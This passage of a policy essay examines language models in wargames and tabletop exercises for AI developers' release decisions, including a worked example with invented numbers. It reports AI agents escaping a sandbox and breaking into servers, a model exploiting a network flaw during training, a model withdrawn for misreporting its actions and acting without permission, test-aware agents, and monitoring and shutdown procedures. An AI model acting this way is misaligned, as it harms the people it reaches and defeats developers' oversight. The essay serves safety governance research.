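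In the largest comparison with experts, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts played a crisis between the United States and China in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models each simulated 80 games. The study compared how often people and models chose each of 21 actions. It found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were worse substitutes for the experts. These counts overstate the agreement, because a gap of 15 percentage points could easily go undetected in samples of this size.

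The simulated discussions also kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Instructing the models to play pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Organisers could not learn from such a discussion when a junior officer would contradict an admiral.

Newer models have mostly been compared with less expert people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with MBA students at American universities in four crisis simulations. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, which had 63 decisions, and 16 to 33 per cent of the time in the second, which had 45. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would match the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

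The drop may have occurred because the students discussed the results of the first round before playing the second, while the models seem to have chosen their second moves without knowing those results. The published prompt asks them for both rounds in one answer. The study also lacks a human benchmark, because only one group of students played each country or organisation. If a second group would have matched half of the first group's choices, then the best model, which matched 54 per cent, would be about as good a stand-in for the first group as the second group would.

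Models did much better than people in an American military experiment on planning tasks, such as protecting a damaged warship. According to Diena.lt's *Ar dirbtinis intelektas gali pakeisti generolus?*, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were acceptable. The AI was 97 per cent faster, and 90 per cent of its options were acceptable. Everyone worked from the same 20-page briefing, but the people were under severe time pressure and some were working outside their specialty. The experiment therefore shows that AI can apply written information faster and better than hurried staff, but not whether it has the judgement of a specialist with twenty years' experience.

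A repeat of the 2024 comparison with experienced officials and the models of late 2026 would be much better evidence. The Marine Corps has at least begun matching people against AI in a wargame tournament, as Wargaming Weekly (2026) noted in *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?*

### An AI as referee

Human referees bring their own beliefs to a game. A language model can judge the same move twice with no record of its first ruling, which a human referee can't do. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, used this to test how much a game's results depend on its referee.

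Epstein took 378 moves from nine runs of a game about AI agents that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players followed a script. Each move came with a claimed chance of success and a list of arguments for and against. The rulebook turns the claim into a target for a 20-sided die by subtracting it from 100, dividing by 5 and adding 1. A claim of 60 per cent gives a target of 9. Each argument for the move adds 1 to the roll and each argument against takes 1 away, up to 3 either way.

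In one case the die roll was 10 and the arguments added 2, so the move succeeded with a total of 12 against a target of 9. When Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target itself, it chose 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same move failed on the same roll.

Epstein kept all the dice rolls the same and changed only the referee. The model acting as referee either adjusted the rulebook's numbers or set its own. The table shows the percentage of moves whose outcome changed when the same model ruled again or when another model replaced it.

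| Change | Model adjusts the rulebook's numbers | Model sets its own numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 rules again | 2.9 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro rules again | 6.1 | 13.5 |
| Gemini replaces Opus | 7.7 | 17.5 |

The amount of freedom given to the model mattered more than the choice of model. Switching models changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same model did, and nine games are too few to be sure the difference is real.

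A panel of four models, ruling by their median judgement, changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The number of successful moves rose only from 271 to 279, so an organiser who checked only the overall success rate would have missed most of these changes.

These changes could also affect the game's conclusions. The conclusion that the players would adopt a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings, and it held in all nine games the first time each referee ruled. The conclusion that the next generation of AI agents would take up their predecessors' work depended on only 15 rulings. It held in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number of games in which it held changed whenever the same model ruled again.

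The models' output gave no useful warning of this. Panel members could mark a ruling as uncertain, but none did in 1,511 rulings. How much they disagreed with one another was also unrelated to whether the panel's ruling differed from the rulebook's.

Epstein measures consistency but not accuracy, because no human referees judged the same moves. A referee can be consistent and still wrong, as the rulebook shows. It always gives the same answer, but it relies on the player's own claim, so a player who exaggerates and claims a 90 per cent chance gets a target of only 3. Epstein also tested software from the Long Game Project, with which he is affiliated, so an independent replication would help.

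Clear rules also helped in tests at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. In November 2025, the Centre let AI play a whole wargame alone. The Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the game produced a coherent story but had "critical procedural failures". Rulings became clearer in a later test with people, once the AI had the rules in a structured format.

However, strict rules may leave out what an experienced referee knows. According to War Room (2026), a few seminars at the US Army War College tried a simpler tabletop exercise after games with strict rules produced mixed results, and used language models to speed up the rulings. Organisers who also want to draw out a human referee's knowledge should have the referee decide each result before reading an AI's fluent account of it.

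### Transcribing and coding the record

BDM took three months to turn the German generals' tapes into a transcript, a job that software can now do in hours. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest also having language models search transcripts for patterns across teams and for moments when a player's stated reason did not fit the decision. A facilitator could use the results in the debrief, while players still remember what they were thinking.

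There is less evidence on how accurate this coding is. Solopova and colleagues had GPT-4o sort explanations into eleven types of argument, and people reviewed a sample, but the paper reports no agreement rate like the ones Militello gave for the nurses' interviews. A fixed list of categories also makes it easy to miss something new, which is a serious weakness when the goal is to find knowledge nobody has written down. Organisers could ask the model to list the passages that fit no category, with timestamps, so that a person can listen to them. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), by a wargame practitioner, similarly leaves it to people to preserve the awkward moments and separate real insights from quirks of the game.

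### Cheap repetitions and unwritten knowledge

The best argument for using language models as players is that they can try variations no panel of experts would have time for. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, both played by AI. They avoided war at first, and again when Red had extra nuclear weapons. When Red also had an explicit objective, to settle a border dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. There were only a few runs of each version, but the effect of the objective would be useful to test on people. An organiser could give it to half of the human teams and let the others set their own.

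Repeated runs of one model mostly show how that model behaves. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 conflict simulations with three older models. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. A planner who used only one of these models would get a precise answer that depended heavily on the choice of model.

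Models may also be too alike. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that simulated groups reproduced the overall level of human cooperation but understated the differences between individuals. This could be a problem in an expert exercise, where the person who disagrees with everyone else may be the one most worth questioning.

The main objection is that models learn from what people have written down. Panda and Reddie point out that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies, while officials discuss their doubts in private. Models learn mostly from the public statements. Panda and Reddie think this helps explain the results of Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where leading models played opposing leaders in nuclear crises and 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons. The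 experiment with Red and Blue suggests that the players' objectives may matter more. In the student simulations, the models' most common justification was stability and de-escalation, the main argument in about a third of their explanations, so models do not consistently favour escalation.

The objection is decisive when organisers want to learn what particular people know. In 1980 the Americans could not have learned from any model which two battalions Balck and von Mellenthin would move, and that choice became available to models only because somebody recorded it.

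It matters less for forecasting, where Green's students did well without special knowledge. Models might do the same job more cheaply, but a fair test would need disputes that are still unresolved, because the outcomes of Green's cases may be in the models' training data. In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025), Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney of RAND similarly accept AI where people can cross-check the results, but warn of a "dangerous mirage of knowledge" if it replaces human judgement.

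Models could also help organisers find knowledge that is not written down. The organisers would give a model the experts' briefing, run it a hundred times, and look for moves that an expert made but the model almost never did. Suppose a model playing Norway waits for NATO's agreement in 95 of 100 runs, but the Norwegian attaché has Norway board the platform without it. The attaché may have knowledge of Norwegian politics or the coast guard that the model lacks, or may be making a mistake. Either way, the facilitator knows which decision to ask about.

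## Exercises for AI developers' safety decisions

The officials in RAND's European exercises had to rely on the developer to tell them how dangerous its AI model was. In real companies, a handful of people decide whether to train, use or release a new model. The companies publish long documents about how they make these decisions, but these leave a lot to the judgement of the people who apply them, which an exercise could help to draw out.

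### What developers write down

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a public document that names dangerous abilities an AI model might acquire and the precautions the company would then take. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists what these documents share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, and some internal and external oversight.

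OpenAI added to its framework in 2026, after safety incidents that summer. In July, AI agents it was testing escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. On 20 September, another model got limited internet access during training by exploiting a badly configured network service. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

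OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, sets out the new process. A model passes through three stages: research inside a sandbox, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to outsiders. It needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. OpenAI does not claim that its safety cases are as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It calls them an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

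Anthropic also relies on written arguments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, for each dangerous ability, developers make a "strong argument" that it will not lead to catastrophe. Anthropic separates its own plans from these recommendations and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations unless other developers do too. It also publishes reports on its models' risks and aims to have outsiders review the reports.

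### What the documents leave to judgement

Anthropic accepts that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if AI progress has doubled in speed and it is "plausible" that automation caused much of the increase. Two careful people could disagree about whether that is plausible, even with the same figures. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

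OpenAI faced a similar problem in August. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of ability needs strong safeguards even during development. OpenAI had determined only that its Astra models "may have" a critical level of cyber capability, but it applied its strictest controls anyway. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the evidence as preliminary, while Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports a firm Critical rating. OpenAI was cautious in acting on weaker evidence than the wording of its framework demanded. Outsiders still don't know how likely a critical ability had to be before OpenAI would act; the threshold could have been 10 per cent or 50.

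It is also hard to tell who can stop a release. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. According to the November post, the advisory group "may" review the decisions about each stage, so it is unclear which ones it will see. In September OpenAI proposed a stricter rule that covers training runs but not releases. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

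Google DeepMind's wording is even looser. *All the labs AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes the company's commitment that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will approve its response to a warning. The commitment then lists three councils joined by "and/or", so a reader cannot tell whether one council could block a release that the other two supported.

The documents are even less informative about what evidence would change a decision. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. These are good reasons, but Jain's quoted remarks include no cut-off. Nobody outside the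 company can tell whether slightly better scores would have changed the decision, or whether OpenAI would have made the same choice if a rival had been about to overtake it.

OpenAI's rule for security alerts is much clearer. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity that caused it. They still have to judge how much evidence is enough to call an alert false. A company could study this with little effort by giving several members of staff the same ten old alerts, some of them real, and comparing their judgements.

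### Putting a number on a safety case

A safety case usually ends in an unqualified claim, for example that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to state how confident a decision-maker should be in such a claim. They used a small, hypothetical piece of a safety case about new kinds of cyberattack. One of its claims was that the company would take its AI offline within a day once the AI was no longer safe. The evidence was a successful test of the emergency procedure, but people might not follow the procedure under pressure. Anyone who puts a probability on this claim is predicting whether executives would switch off a profitable product.

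To get such probabilities, Barrett and colleagues ran a Delphi study with language models in place of experts. Fifty copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, took on 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and then answered again. This continued until the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, for at most five rounds. The final average gave the most weight to the copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

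The researchers first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than Metaculus's human forecasters, even though the humans had more recent information. But its probabilities were less extreme, so they may have been less informative.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight doubts about a published safety case template was to hold up. The doubt that models would scheme to get around their training came out at 19 per cent. The other seven fell between 62 and 73 per cent, including the doubts that developers have a financial reason to avoid shutdowns (67 per cent) and that overall test scores miss a model's real abilities (68 per cent). When the researchers ran the procedure ten times, the results for each doubt had a standard deviation of 4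 to 7 points. Most of the differences between the seven are no larger than this, so the panel barely ranked them.

Barrett and colleagues see the small variation between runs as an advantage because it lets other people reproduce the figures. But fifty copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Giving more weight to steady answers favours panellists who don't change their minds, whereas Cooke's classical model gives more weight to those who do well on seed questions.

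The most useful result is that each part of a safety case needs more confidence than the whole. The piece of the safety case had seven parts, all of which had to hold. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole, the researchers needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90 per cent confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would be only 48 per cent. This calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that no claim has a second line of support. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are very hard to get, but that trying to get them improves the safety case.

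The panel also knew nothing about the executives whose behaviour it was predicting. An exercise in which those executives have to decide whether to order a shutdown would give more direct evidence, although a shutdown in an exercise costs the company nothing.

### Disclosing how a warning becomes a decision

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers plan mainly to prevent harm and have not worked out with others what to do when prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but be unable to improve itself further. Cloud providers, governments and rival developers would each have to respond without knowing what the others intended. Mengesha therefore wants developers to disclose how a warning sign would lead to action, as well as which signs they are watching for.

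Under this proposal, a public authority would keep a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for each, stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The details could stay confidential. Even the smallest version would include regular tabletop exercises.

Mengesha expects companies to resist, because a vague policy leaves managers free to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. Some companies may also file plans that they cannot or will not carry out. The exercises could reveal this if the authority put a company's managers through a scenario without reminding them of the plan they had filed for it, then compared their decisions with the plan. If the plan calls for cutting off the model within a day, and the managers spend most of that day arguing about who can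 give the order, the company knows it needs to settle that question in advance.

### What developers have rehearsed

Developers run exercises, but very little about them is public. In October 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reproduces the story, gives no details of how the exercises work or their results. Axios also reported that executives at several companies were preparing for a public and political revolt after an AI disaster, mainly by trying to educate members of Congress. Anthropic declined to comment. This kind of planning covers what to do after the harm has happened, so it would reveal little about how the same executives decide whether to release a model.

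Anthropic promised in the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to develop "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) credits that policy with "incident readiness exercises", which are presumably also about responding to incidents.

The rehearsal with the most published detail tested software. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI replayed the records of the July break-in through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's servers. The replay could not show what the person who received the alert would have done. The real incident in September is better evidence of that, because the system flagged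 the breach within 15 minutes and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Staff from AI companies have also played Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise, but those games are about an international race. No developer appears to have published the scenario, choices and reasoning from an exercise about releasing a model.

### A worked example: 9 failures in 1,000 tests

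The following design is only an illustration, and the company, the model and all the numbers are invented.

A company wants to release an AI agent that writes software. The company's framework forbids release if the agent takes unauthorised actions, such as deleting files nobody asked it to delete, in 1 per cent or more of test tasks. In the latest evaluation, the agent took such actions in 9 of 1,000 tasks, or 0.9 per cent.

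The agent has passed, but someone who began with no opinion about its true rate of unauthorised actions should now think there is about a 46 per cent chance that the rate is above 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that it was below 1 per cent, they would need to see no more than four unauthorised actions in 1,000 tasks. The framework doesn't specify how sure the company has to be.

Six people play the heads of research, safety, security and product, the chief lawyer and the chief executive, all jobs they hold or have held in real life. A release needs four votes. The facilitator doesn't report to any of the players, so they can't order a change to the game. Two experts from outside the company receive the safety case a week in advance and look for weaknesses. A second team of six deputies and former managers plays the same scenario at the same time in another room.

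Before play, each player privately answers 12 seed questions, most of them drawn from the company's past evaluations:

- In how many of 800 test tasks did the previous model take an unauthorised action?
- What percentage of last month's security alerts turned out to be false?
- How many days after an earlier release did the first customer report lost files?

Players who worked on an evaluation will already know its results, so the organisers need spare questions. A few should be about results due in the next month, which nobody can know yet. The organisers can score the answers with Cooke's classical model. A player whose 90 per cent ranges contain 9 of the 12 true answers may well be calibrated, but one whose ranges contain only 5 is almost certainly overconfident.

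The exercise then has four steps. In each, every player privately writes down their probability that the agent's true rate is above 1 per cent when it does not know it is being tested, and whether they would vote to release the agent. They do this before discussing the new information, except in the third step, where the discussion is the new information.

1. The players read a three-page safety case and the test result. They also write down what evidence would change their vote.
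2. In the first inject, an analyst reports that the agent recognised 400 of the tasks as tests. It took two unauthorised actions in those tasks and seven in the other 600, a rate of 1.2 per cent.
3. The outside experts challenge the safety case. For example, they ask why no test task lasted more than an hour when customers will leave the agent running overnight.
4. In the second inject, the players learn that a rival will release a similar agent next week. After a final discussion, they vote.

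The first inject is deliberately ambiguous. Even if recognising a test did not affect the agent's behaviour, there would be about a 23 per cent chance that two or fewer of the nine unauthorised actions fell in those 400 tasks. The players have to decide whether to ignore the breakdown, throw out the 400 tasks or ask for a new evaluation.

The second inject contains no information about the agent, so the players' probabilities should stay the same. Their votes may change, and they could have a respectable reason. Anthropic argues in its policy that the world could become less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on. But a player may also change their vote simply because they are afraid of losing customers.

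Suppose the two teams give these answers:

| Step | Team 1: median probability | Team 1: votes to release | Team 2: median probability | Team 2: votes to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | 15% | 5 of 6 | 20% | 5 of 6 |
| Breakdown of the result | 50% | 2 of 6 | 45% | 3 of 6 |
| Outside challenge | 60% | 1 of 6 | 55% | 2 of 6 |
| Rival's release | 60% | 4 of 6 | 55% | 2 of 6 |

Team 1 releases the agent and Team 2 does not. An ordinary record of Team 1's decision would accurately include the rate of 0.9 per cent, which was below the limit, and the managers' approval of the release. It would leave out that the typical team member thought the agent was probably above the limit, and that three people changed their votes because of a competitor that does not appear in the framework.

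After the vote, the facilitator can find the team's actual limit by changing only the number of unauthorised actions and whether there is a rival. The players again vote in private. Team 1's majority decisions might look like this:

| Unauthorised actions in 1,000 tasks | Written rule | Team 1 without a rival | Team 1 with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Release | Release | Release |
| 9 | Release | Do not release | Release |
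| 12 | Do not release | Do not release | Release |
| 15 | Do not release | Do not release | Do not release |

The company's written limit is 10 unauthorised actions. The team is stricter than that when there is no rival, stopping somewhere between 5 and 9, but with a rival it would break the rule and release the agent after 12. The board has to know about this difference before it can respond by rewriting the rule or telling the managers to follow it.

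The votes also show how much the outcome depends on the procedure. Under a rule that let any manager veto a release, like the one OpenAI proposes for training runs, Team 1's two objectors would have stopped this one. The company should test that rule in a separate exercise, because people may vote differently when one vote is enough to block a release.

Two teams are enough to show that the same framework and evidence can lead to opposite decisions, but too few to estimate how often each decision would occur. The difference between four votes and two could easily be chance.

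### Interviews and a check on accuracy

The organisers record both teams and use software to transcribe the recordings. Within a day or two, an interviewer takes each player through the recording, pausing wherever that player's vote changed and asking questions from the critical decision method. The three people in Team 1 who changed their votes at the end are the most interesting. One might say that the rival's agent is more dangerous, so customers would be better off with this one, and another that the chief executive's tone made it obvious what the answer would be.

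These two explanations call for different remedies. The company could write the first into its framework, where the board and outside reviewers can argue with it. The second is a reason to collect votes before the chief executive speaks. The player could also have made up either explanation afterwards, so the interviewer should test it. A player who really cared about the danger from the rival's agent should vote against release if that agent turns out to be safer.

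The exercise reveals the managers' judgement, but an invented agent has no true rate to compare with their probabilities. A company could instead base the scenario on one of its retired models, under a different name. After the exercise, it could run that model on several thousand new tasks that resemble real work and check whether the rate was above 1 per cent. One such result would not show whether anyone was well calibrated, but together with the seed questions it would provide some initial evidence.

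### Would it work at a real company?

Managers who know that an auditor will read their answers may answer more cautiously than they would act in a real decision. Private voting does not prevent this if the auditor sees the votes. The best check is to use the same short form in real release reviews, recording the probability, the vote and the evidence that would change it. If managers stop a release at 50 per cent in exercises but approve one at the same probability in real reviews, their exercise answers mostly reflect how they want to appear. A company could also run some exercises for its own use, with no auditor present, and see whether the answers differ.

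Even a sincere player has less at stake in an exercise, because nobody loses a bonus or a large customer when an invented product is late. An exercise will therefore probably understate how much commercial pressure affects decisions, and the gap in Team 1's table could be larger in reality. A bad result is more informative than a good one, because managers who give way to an imaginary rival may well give way to a real one, while holding firm in an exercise is much weaker evidence of how they would act under real pressure.

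For the same reason, a company should not use a successful exercise as evidence of safety. The hypothetical safety case that Barrett and colleagues examined did something close to this when it cited a successful test of the emergency procedure. Mengesha similarly worries that people may treat filed plans as sufficient preparation. It would be safer to use exercises only to raise doubts about a safety case, and to report how many of those doubts the company has resolved.

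Records of the exercise create a legal risk. A transcript in which managers release a product they think is probably over the limit would be hard to defend in court if the product later hurt someone. Using an invented model reduces the risk, because the transcript then contains no statement about a real product, but a lawyer could still use it to show how the managers usually behave. The company could keep the votes and probabilities by role, without names, and delete the recording after the interviews, but then nobody could check the interviewers' conclusions later. Some companies will decide that the exercise is not worth the risk, and they may be right from their own point of view.

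Written safety cases are much easier to audit than exercises. A reviewer can go through one line by line, check each piece of evidence and come back to it a year later. An exercise takes 12 senior people most of a day, plus the interviews, and produces a messier record. It makes sense to start with the safety case and hold exercises, perhaps once or twice a year, for the judgements it leaves open.

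Outsiders can also help with the document. Barrett and colleagues point out that people who write a safety case for their own product want it to succeed, and recommend three rounds of criticism: by the team itself, by colleagues who did not work on it, and by outsiders. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found the system could launch by accident. One reviewer thought they had discovered this partly because they had not set out to confirm that the system was safe. The outside experts in the worked example have the same job, but the exercise also shows how managers respond to the criticism.

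### Auditors and confidentiality

Outside auditors may soon be able to ask for such exercises. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, when they also aim to have had the board committee meet.

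Exercises are not one of the four layers, but they could help the auditor find out whether the controls work, because some controls consist of people making decisions. An auditor can test OpenAI's system for halting a model by timing it, but testing a release review requires watching people review something. An auditor who waits for a real release sees only the cases that happen to come up. The exercise results could go to the board committee, which can change the framework and whose members did not take part.

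Companies will worry about revealing their secrets, and the terms of a recent outside assessment at OpenAI show how difficult this concern can be to address. In November OpenAI let four organisations begin assessments inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account of the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

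Apollo cannot publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable for an assessment that relies mostly on training data and test results. The evidence from an exercise is almost entirely what employees say and choose, so under the same rule OpenAI could keep most of it out of a report by declining to attest. Apollo could disclose only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

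An auditor who wants to run exercises should therefore agree separate terms before the first one. Using an invented model makes this easier, because the scenario need not contain any of the company's technical secrets. The auditor could publish the scenario and each team's votes and median probabilities, and give the transcript only to the board committee. In the worked example, outsiders could then see without the transcript that one team released the agent even though its members thought the agent was probably over the limit.
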